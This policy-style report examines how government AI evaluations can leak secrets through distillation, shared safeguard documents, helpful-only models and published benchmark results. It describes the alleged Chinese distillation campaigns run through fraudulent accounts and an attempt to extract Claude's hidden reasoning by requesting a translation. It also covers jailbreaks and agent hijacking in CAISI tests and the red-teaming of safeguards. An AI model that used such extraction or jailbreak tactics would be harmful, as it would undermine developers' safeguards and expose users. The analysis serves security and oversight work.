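A model's reasoning style offers vaguer clues about its training. Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to high scores on the problems the model attempts. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 reports that this training led an early version, R1-Zero, to stop and re-examine its own work, and also to mix languages within a single chain of thought. An evaluator who saw mixed languages in another model's raw chains of thought might guess that its developer had rewarded correct answers but not readable reasoning. The guess could easily be wrong, because a model trained on R1-Zero's chains of thought would pick up the same habits.

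Token counts and scores show more reliably how much a model gains from thinking for longer. If a model solves 30 percent of tasks with 10,000 tokens per attempt, 40 percent with 20,000 and 50 percent with 40,000, it gains ten percentage points each time the tokens double. A competitor could compare these results with its own model's to see whether its model is worse at reasoning or is just given fewer tokens to reason with.

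Evaluators may also see several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. Suppose checkpoints saved after 5, 10 and 20 trillion tokens score 40, 46 and 52 percent on a test. The score rose six points with each doubling, so training on 40 trillion tokens might raise it to 58 percent. If the scores were instead 50, 52 and 52 percent, the developer would probably gain little by continuing in the same way.

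The gain in scores from each doubling of scale would be among the most useful things a competitor could learn from a test, since it helps predict how good the next model will be. But an evaluator who knows only the order of the checkpoints can't calculate it. Scores can also jump late in training for reasons unrelated to scale, for example when the developer starts teaching the model to use tools.

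### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student reads a prompt and the teacher's answer to it. At each point in the answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. For an answer of *n* tokens, the quantity it tries to reduce is:

*loss* = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(*token*)

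Here *p*(*token*) is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. If the student gave it a probability of 0.1, the token adds 2.3 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts that to 0.7. Over many examples, the student learns to produce the kind of answer the teacher would have given.

The student model can learn more from each token if its training data also includes the probabilities the teacher model gave to the alternatives. For example, if the teacher gave two words similar probabilities, the student can learn that as well as which word was chosen. Test records with log-probabilities are therefore better training material per token than plain text.

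Transcripts of hard tasks are especially valuable because the student model would rarely solve them unaided. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developer must pay for about 1,000 attempts to get one good example, while a teacher model that succeeds 30 percent of the time produces about three in every ten attempts. An evaluator's scores also show which attempts worked, so a thief wouldn't have to sort them.

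Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to Anthropic, companies that target a competitor's model may want its answers or tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that the scores could guide another model's training. A government's test set contains tasks with scoring instructions, which would be useful to a thief for reinforcement learning even if they saw no answers.

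### The allegations against Chinese developers

American companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models since at least January 2025, when OpenAI said DeepSeek may have distilled its models. As Hurel and colleagues note, OpenAI was alleging misuse of its ordinary commercial service, not a break-in. In a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed.

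Eleven days later, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

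In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven Chinese laboratories, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Five campaigns accounted for nearly 200 million exchanges, of which Anthropic attributed 151 million between May and July to Alibaba, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even so, at least 122 million of the exchanges in the September figure were missing from the June one. Either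 Alibaba's alleged activity grew enormously in the summer or Anthropic had missed most of it at first.

The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, made their own accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and put the campaigns' total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

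There have been few replies to the accusations. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and saw the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's progress.

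Large-scale querying very likely took place. Anthropic described its methods in some detail and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their services. But Anthropic is the accuser, and the exact numbers come from its private logs. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it uses the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

The evidence that distillation was the "core" of Chinese development is much weaker. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much those exchanges improved a model.

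The agencies advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which could interfere with government testing. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills, and a government test can look similar on a smaller scale. If a developer mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator would get worse answers and might underestimate the model. The developer can prevent this by exempting the evaluator's accounts, but that requires marking which traffic comes from the government.

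### Whether leaked test records could support distillation

A rough estimate shows how a large government test compares with these campaigns. An evaluator might ask 2,000 short questions ten times each, for 20,000 exchanges. It might also run 200 longer tasks, such as breaking into a test network, ten times each. If every attempt takes 100 steps, each a separate request to the model, these tasks add 200,000 exchanges, for a total of 220,000. Real tests could be several times larger or smaller.

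| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Compared with the hypothetical test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.7 times |
| Moonshot, disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 15 times |
| MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 59 times |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 29 million | 130 times |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 690 times |

The test is larger than DeepSeek's alleged campaign but much smaller than Alibaba's. It also covers only 2,200 different tasks, and a student model learns less from ten solutions to one problem than from one solution to each of ten problems. A government's full archive would be more valuable. If all of CAISI's first 40 evaluations had been this large, which is unlikely, the archive would hold 8.8 million exchanges, more than Moonshot's alleged campaign and fewer than MiniMax's.

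A competitor could also buy most of this material. If each reply is 1,000 tokens long and the model rereads 20,000 tokens of earlier work at each step of the longer tasks, the whole test would cost about $25,000 at illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Breaking into a government computer to steal records of a released model's answers hardly seems worthwhile, since it would save a competitor only that sum and the trouble of getting around the developer's blocks.

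Records of an unreleased model are more tempting because nobody can buy access to the model yet. MiniMax's alleged switch to the new Claude within a day suggests that distillers value the latest model highly, and pre-deployment transcripts could give them a head start of several weeks. Transcripts from a helpful-only model may contain answers that the public version will never give. The main danger of these transcripts is that they could help someone build a weapon, even if nobody trains a model on them.

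Sensitive material about AI training has leaked by accident before. Hurel and colleagues describe an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in refining the company's models, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. None of the distillation allegations involves a government evaluator's records.

### Why raw chains of thought are different

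Raw chains of thought are harder to get because Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Сизов describes the full chain as the main target of distillation. One attacker tried to get it by pretending to need a translation and asking Claude to put its working notes into Japanese. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. That produces a plausible explanation, which may differ from the reasoning the model used. An evaluator whose logs include raw chains already has the original reasoning.

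A student model may need very few of another model's outputs to learn from it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, each paired with a chain of thought and an answer from one of Google's Gemini models. After training, the open model answered 15 of the 30 questions in a mathematics competition correctly, up from 8. The researchers had chosen the training questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and training on the whole pool did little better.

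The hypothetical government test contains 22,000 attempts, so it would yield far more chains than that experiment used. If the developer had supplied the chains in raw form, leaked records from a single test could plausibly support some distillation. A leading Chinese company's model would probably gain less than the model in the experiment, which had not yet learned to reason at length. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems, to distill R1 into smaller models. Chains from hacking tasks would mainly teach hacking and related programming skills.

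Evaluators still have good reasons to ask for raw chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues point out that these chains help a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or appears to be underperforming, and can expose dangerous reasoning that the final answer doesn't show. The same researchers report that outside evaluators have recently had more access to chains of thought, though it remains inconsistent.

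## What developers disclose to evaluators besides the model

Developers also give evaluators information that querying the model would rarely reveal, such as how a safeguard works, what the company's own tests found and when it plans to release a model. In the best-documented cases, most of this information concerned safeguards. An attacker could use such details immediately, but much of what is shared about safeguards goes out of date within weeks or months. Developers seem to have shared much less about training methods, which could help a competitor for years.

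### The 2025 tests with OpenAI and Anthropic

The fullest public record is in two accounts that the companies published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. CAISI got early access, which helped its staff understand the system's architecture, and later tested the released product. It found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

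UK AISI's work lasted longer and required more material. From May, it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models and internal policy guidance on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitors, separate models used to detect dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections for the testers, including the system that bans abusive accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its software, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers, the models that sort harmful text from harmless text.

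Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for attempts to get dangerous help. Both institutes tested several versions, some before release. Anthropic gave them details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, internal safeguards reports and a detailed content policy that included specific prohibited requests. The institutes could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt. They found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic patched some of them, but redesigned the safeguards' architecture in response to one because a patch would have stopped only that particular attack.

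These lists of shared material come from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and safeguard details but doesn't list them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts. None of the four accounts mentions a leak, but all four organisations had reason to present the work as a success.

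### Safeguard descriptions

An evaluator who knows how a safeguard works can go straight to its likely weak points, and so could an attacker with the same documents. OpenAI acknowledged that UK AISI found some failures that malicious users, without its access and expertise, would have had much more trouble finding. That is good evidence that the documents would help an attacker, although nobody has published a comparison of testing with and without them.

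Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' testing and safety, outlines how the company blocks harmful hacking requests. A detector monitors the model's activations in every conversation and sends suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. A leak would do more damage if it exposed details that such an outline omits, such as the score at which the system blocks a request or a list of unfixed weaknesses.

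A rival could use the same documents to build better safeguards. That would reduce the original developer's lead but might make the public safer. An investor would care more about the list of unfixed weaknesses, since a serious one could delay a product.

### Helpful-only versions

A helpful-only version is the most directly dangerous thing a developer provides, because anyone who can use it can get help that the public model would refuse to give. It shows evaluators what the model can do and also helps them test safeguards. At Anthropic, testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against versions with increasingly strong safeguards.

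Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help conduct a cyberattack. Someone who stole an honest evaluator's login could do the same. If the developer had also switched off its banning system, as OpenAI did for UK AISI, the thief would face one fewer obstacle. A competitor could train its own model on answers from the helpful-only model that customers can't get, but an investor would learn little from them.

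The developer can close the evaluator's account when the test ends but can't take back the answers the evaluator has saved. If those answers include workable instructions for making a pathogen, they will still be dangerous when the model is obsolete.

### Internal test results and training summaries

Evaluators can use a developer's own test results to look for gaps in its testing. For example, the company may have tested the model only with its safeguards on, so the results would understate how dangerous the model would be if someone got past them. Some developers share very little. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI only confirmed to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

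Full test reports are more useful to the evaluator, but also to anyone who steals them. Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts of internal tests could contain hazardous details about pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. They could also reveal how the developer built its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A rival could copy the scaffolding to get better results from its existing model. Hurel and colleagues say an evaluator may also see the developer's threat models, which describe how the company expects people to misuse its model. An attacker could get ideas from them.

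Some outside assessments now rely more on such information than on the evaluator's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes METR's assessment of how well Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed an Anthropic employee. It also used a source it said it couldn't disclose, and it ran only a few tests of its own. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic redacted many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up its research. A government evaluator studying the same question would have good reason to ask for those measures, and a competitor could use them to judge how soon Anthropic's next model might arrive.

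Training summaries help evaluators predict what dangerous knowledge a model may have. Suppose a developer says it removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, but the model still answers hard questions about those viruses correctly. Either the filter missed something or the model pieced the answers together from other material. The evaluator can investigate this knowing only which topics the developer excluded, without the full data recipe that a competitor would need.

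There is little sign that developers have handed over such recipes. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no frontier developer appeared to have disclosed more than basic information about its training data to outside evaluators. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists training data or training methods among what it shared in 2025. The Congressional Research Service expects the new American framework to bring more probing questions about training, which could lead developers to disclose more.

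### Release dates

Evaluators need to know roughly when a model will come out so they can finish testing while the developer still has time to act on the results. In May 2025, UK AISI began testing safeguards for products that OpenAI released in July and August, so its staff probably knew about those products months before the public did. Under Executive Order 14409's 30-day window, officials could infer when a test starts that the model will probably be released to trusted partners in about a month.

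A competitor that knew the launch date could release its own model or cut its prices first. An investor could use the date to trade other companies' shares, even if the developer's own shares weren't publicly traded. For example, if the new model's launch lowered the share price of an accounting software company by 5 percent, an investor who had bet $1 million against those shares would gain about $50,000. The date would be worth more to an investor who also knew that the model had done unusually well on accounting tasks.

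Evaluators may also be the first outsiders to learn that a launch could be delayed, for example if they find a serious weakness two weeks before the planned date. Leaks of launch dates remain a hypothetical concern, since none of the four accounts of the 2025 tests mentions one.

### How much time and documentation evaluators get

UK AISI spent months on OpenAI's safeguards but had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, repeat failed ones, or make much use of extra documents. Giving a team 300 pages of documents for a five-day test therefore exposes the developer's secrets without improving the test much.

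Recent system cards show how much access still varies. For the Anthropic card of June 2026, UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Claude Mythos 5 and chose which cyber capabilities to examine. The card also covers UK AISI's work on safeguards, alignment and chain-of-thought monitoring. Three months later, UK AISI reportedly got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations did. The Financial Times called this the first such case for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. TNW had not verified the report, and Anthropic had given no public explanation, so it is unclear whether confidentiality concerns played a part. METR had ten business days with the same model, half the usual minimum under the EU code of practice.

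These cases may not be typical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It accepts that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, but argues that outsiders can't properly check a company's claims without access to those details.

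### How long the secrets stay valuable

A weakness in a safeguard usually stops being useful to attackers once the developer fixes it. Because the model runs on the developer's servers, one fix can protect every customer at once, whereas attackers can keep exploiting a flaw in ordinary software on computers that haven't been updated. The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were therefore valuable secrets for about a day after it reported them. A weakness that requires a redesign, like the one at Anthropic, probably needs to stay secret for longer.

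Old records of weaknesses can still be somewhat useful to attackers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, CAISI tested both the earlier and the new safeguards on that model. Someone with detailed records of both could compare them to see what Anthropic had changed, then look for the same problem in another company's model.

Training methods can stay valuable for longer because a developer may use the same method for several generations of models, and outsiders can't easily work it out from the finished model. But competitors sometimes catch up quickly. OpenAI kept the method behind o1-preview secret when it released the model in September 2024, but DeepSeek published a method for training a strong reasoning model four months later.

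| Material | When it loses most of its value to outsiders | What the evaluator should do with its records |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed weakness | When the developer fixes it | Restrict access until then; afterwards keep what it needs to retest later models |
| Safeguard design | When the developer replaces it | Delete detailed documents once testing of that version ends |
| Release date | When the developer announces it | Keep it secret until then |
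| Internal test scores | Mostly at release, when customers can run their own tests | Keep the scores that support its conclusions |
| Training method | When competitors find an equivalent, possibly after years | Return or delete documents as soon as it has finished its analysis |
| Dangerous answers from a helpful-only model | Possibly never | Keep as few copies as possible |

The evaluator should delete training documents early because the risk of theft grows the longer it keeps them. Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance of breaking into its archive in any given year. If the archive describes a weakness in the model and the developer fixes it within a month, the chance of a theft while that information is still useful is about 0.17 percent. If a training method stays valuable for five years and the evaluator keeps the documents throughout, the chance is almost 10 percent. Deleting them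 after three months cuts it to 0.5 percent.

Deleting the developer's documents makes it harder to check the evaluator's work later. If someone uses a model that passed its tests to commit a serious crime, investigators will want to know what the testers saw. They could answer many of their questions from the evaluator's own prompts, scores and reasoning, if those were kept, but they couldn't tell whether the testers overlooked a warning in a deleted document.

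## What published test results tell competitors and foreign governments

How much competitors and foreign governments learn from a published test result depends mostly on whether they could have tested the model themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the weights, and run almost any test on it. Outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released, so a report on it could tell them much more. The US government's best-known reports cover Chinese models that were already public, but they also contain detailed scores for the American models in the comparison.

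### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other federal agencies.

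The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. DeepSeek did even worse on security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates".

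In December 2025, CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model at the time of release. Kimi solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. CAISI also found that Kimi agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent of the time in English.

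The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) judged the model to be about eight months behind the leading American ones. It published these scores, in percent:

| What the benchmark tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
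| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics competitions (average of three) | 98 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek had become more competitive on cost since the previous autumn. Its V4 Pro model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

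### How CAISI turns scores into a lag in months

To combine the benchmarks into one number, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats each model as a student with some level of ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with some level of difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

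A model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Suppose model A has an ability of 1, model B has an ability of 2, and both attempt tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Task difficulty | Model A's chance | Model B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |

If a test has 100 tasks at each difficulty, A should solve about 150 of the 300 and B about 195. In practice, CAISI knows only which tasks each model solved, so it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. For the V4 Pro report, it did this for 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains. The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, because the method accounts for each task's difficulty.

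CAISI then converts ability into a rating similar to a chess player's Elo rating. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI measures the lag in months by plotting the ratings of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitting a straight line to each group. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. If the American line reaches 800 points in August 2025 and the Chinese line reaches 800 in April 2026, China is eight months behind. CAISI also found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

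The rating has a small margin of error, which CAISI put at 28 points either way for V4 Pro. That is just over half a month of progress if the best American models gain 50 points a month. The choice of tests makes a much bigger difference, as other estimates for the same model show. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) based its estimate on the institute's own cyber tasks, and CAISI based another on DeepSeek's self-reported scores.

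| Tests | How V4 Pro compared | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

### Criticisms of the lag estimate

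CAISI's estimate depends heavily on three benchmarks, which test hacking, software rewriting and abstract puzzles. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on those three, and was ahead or no more than five points behind on the others. CAISI built two of the three itself. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought the results probably showed that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, in which the US government finds that American models do best on tests only the government can run.

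The first explanation is more plausible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and the puzzle test, which also showed a large gap, came from an independent foundation. Private tests are harder to game because developers can't train on the questions. But outsiders can't rerun them, so they have to trust that CAISI tested each model fairly.

A single rating also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of website coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. But a week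 after the release, the British and American institutes found K3 far behind in hacking. Both findings can be right, because the size of the lag depends on which ability is tested.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once scores approach 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that this made GPT-5.5 look about as good at hacking as the April version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was much better at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Limits on computing power can distort the comparison too. The UK AI Security Institute found that giving models more computing power changes both their measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. A model that needs many tokens to do its best work may therefore look further behind than it is when tested under a tight limit.

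Even an accurate lag in months can mislead if the pace of progress changes. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind, less than earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now". In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). A model five months behind the leader can handle tasks about two-thirds as long at the slower pace, but only about half as long at the faster pace.

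### What competitors learn about released models

These reports showed DeepSeek how its models did on tests it couldn't run. V4 Pro's weak results on hidden tasks suggested that its high public scores overstated its general ability. DeepSeek may have suspected this but couldn't easily measure it with tests its own staff had chosen. The 2025 report also showed where its security was weakest, but a score like 94 percent doesn't reveal how to fix the problem, and DeepSeek could have tried common jailbreaks itself.

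American companies also learned about each other. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 18 points on PortBench and 25 on the hacking test. Anthropic could buy access to GPT-5.5 but couldn't test it on CAISI's private tasks. To learn roughly the same thing, Anthropic would have to write its own software-rewriting tasks, which an AI company could easily do. The comparison was slightly unfair to Anthropic because Opus 4.6 was about two months older.

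Long-term comparisons are harder for a competitor to reproduce, because it would have to run similar tests on dozens of models as they come out. A foreign government can use CAISI's trend lines and UK AISI's doubling times to see how quickly the best American models are improving. The length of tasks that models can complete grows nearly threefold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and nearly sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A ministry deciding how quickly to replace vulnerable government software would want to know which rate is closer to the truth.

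Cost figures could also help a foreign agency decide whether many cheap attempts at an attack would be better than a few expensive ones. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get nearly as far. Both models were publicly available, so the agency could produce such figures itself, but it would first have to build a comparable network.

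The most sensitive information about released models comes from versions that customers can't use. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with closed American models tested with their safety filters switched off. One benchmark contained 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code they liked, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 never achieved it. In a simulated network attack, the American models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, and K3 completed 17.

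A foreign defence ministry that opened a paid account and gave the American models the same tasks would have run into the filters. From the report, it learned roughly what the models could do for a user with unrestricted access, such as an American agency or someone who had stolen the weights. The report doesn't name the American models in these comparisons, so the ministry wouldn't know which company's weights were most worth stealing.

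### Why results on unreleased models are more valuable

A published report can inform competitors and foreign governments about a model that most of them cannot test themselves. When the UK AI Security Institute published its results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Anthropic had given access only to selected organisations. The model succeeded at 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

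The report gave competitors evidence that current methods could produce a model able to carry out an entire cyberattack, which could justify spending more to build one. It also showed governments without access to the model that they should patch their systems quickly. But Anthropic had already announced that the model was very good at hacking, so the institute mainly added independent confirmation and exact figures.

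Results for an unannounced model would be more revealing. Suppose a government reported that an unreleased model had scored 1,500 on CAISI's scale, when the best public model had scored 1,260. The new model's odds of solving a task would be nearly four times those of the public model. A competitor about to launch a model rated 1,300 might cut its price or wait until it had something better. A foreign intelligence service might start looking for people with access to the new model.

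The known reports largely avoid this problem. The British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in November and December 2024, after both models had come out.

### How UK AISI has named models, and whether code names work

UK AISI hid the names of the five language models in its first technical report, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were already in public use. The institute gave them hacking challenges, software tasks and more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, and it tried to get past the safeguards of four of them. It sent each developer detailed findings on its own model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted at the time that outsiders didn't know which models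 these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

The institute's openness has followed no steady trend since then. It named both models in the joint reports of late 2024, then combined two years of tests into general trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. In 2026 it published named reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the joint report on Kimi K3 in July that year gives averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. The two institutes have not publicly explained that choice.

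Code names offer little protection if a report gives detailed scores on public benchmarks for models that anyone can use. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking provides a way to test this. Suppose it had hidden the names of the three American models:

| Benchmark | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |

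A competitor could run the same three benchmarks on GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss and look for the closest match to Models 1, 2 and 3. Its scores would differ somewhat from the published ones because it would use different prompts and tools. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. But every pair of models differs by more than 23 points on at least one benchmark, so the competitor could still match all three correctly even if each of its scores were off by up to 11 points. Models 1, 2 and 3 are GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss.

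The colour names given to models in the 2024 results would have been harder to decode. Many of the questions were private, and scores on the public ones were imprecise. On the 83 challenges aimed at high school students, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. There were also more than five plausible candidates. But the text contained other clues. Green complied with up to 28 percent of the private harmful questions even without a jailbreak, and Yellow gave more incomplete science answers than the other models. Each developer could also recognise its own colour from its detailed findings, leaving fewer possibilities for the others.

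The July 2026 report gives even less detail. It states that the most capable models finished the simulated network attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* had earlier reported six in ten for Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5, so Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate for the model that succeeded six times.

But a match on one small number is weak evidence. Suppose that four models are equally likely candidates, that UK AISI would have reused its old figure for Mythos Preview, and that each of the other three had a 20 percent chance of scoring exactly six. The match would then raise the probability that the model is Mythos Preview from 25 percent to about 63 percent. The report also describes the models that finished the attack as publicly released, which doesn't fit a preview that only selected organisations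 could use.

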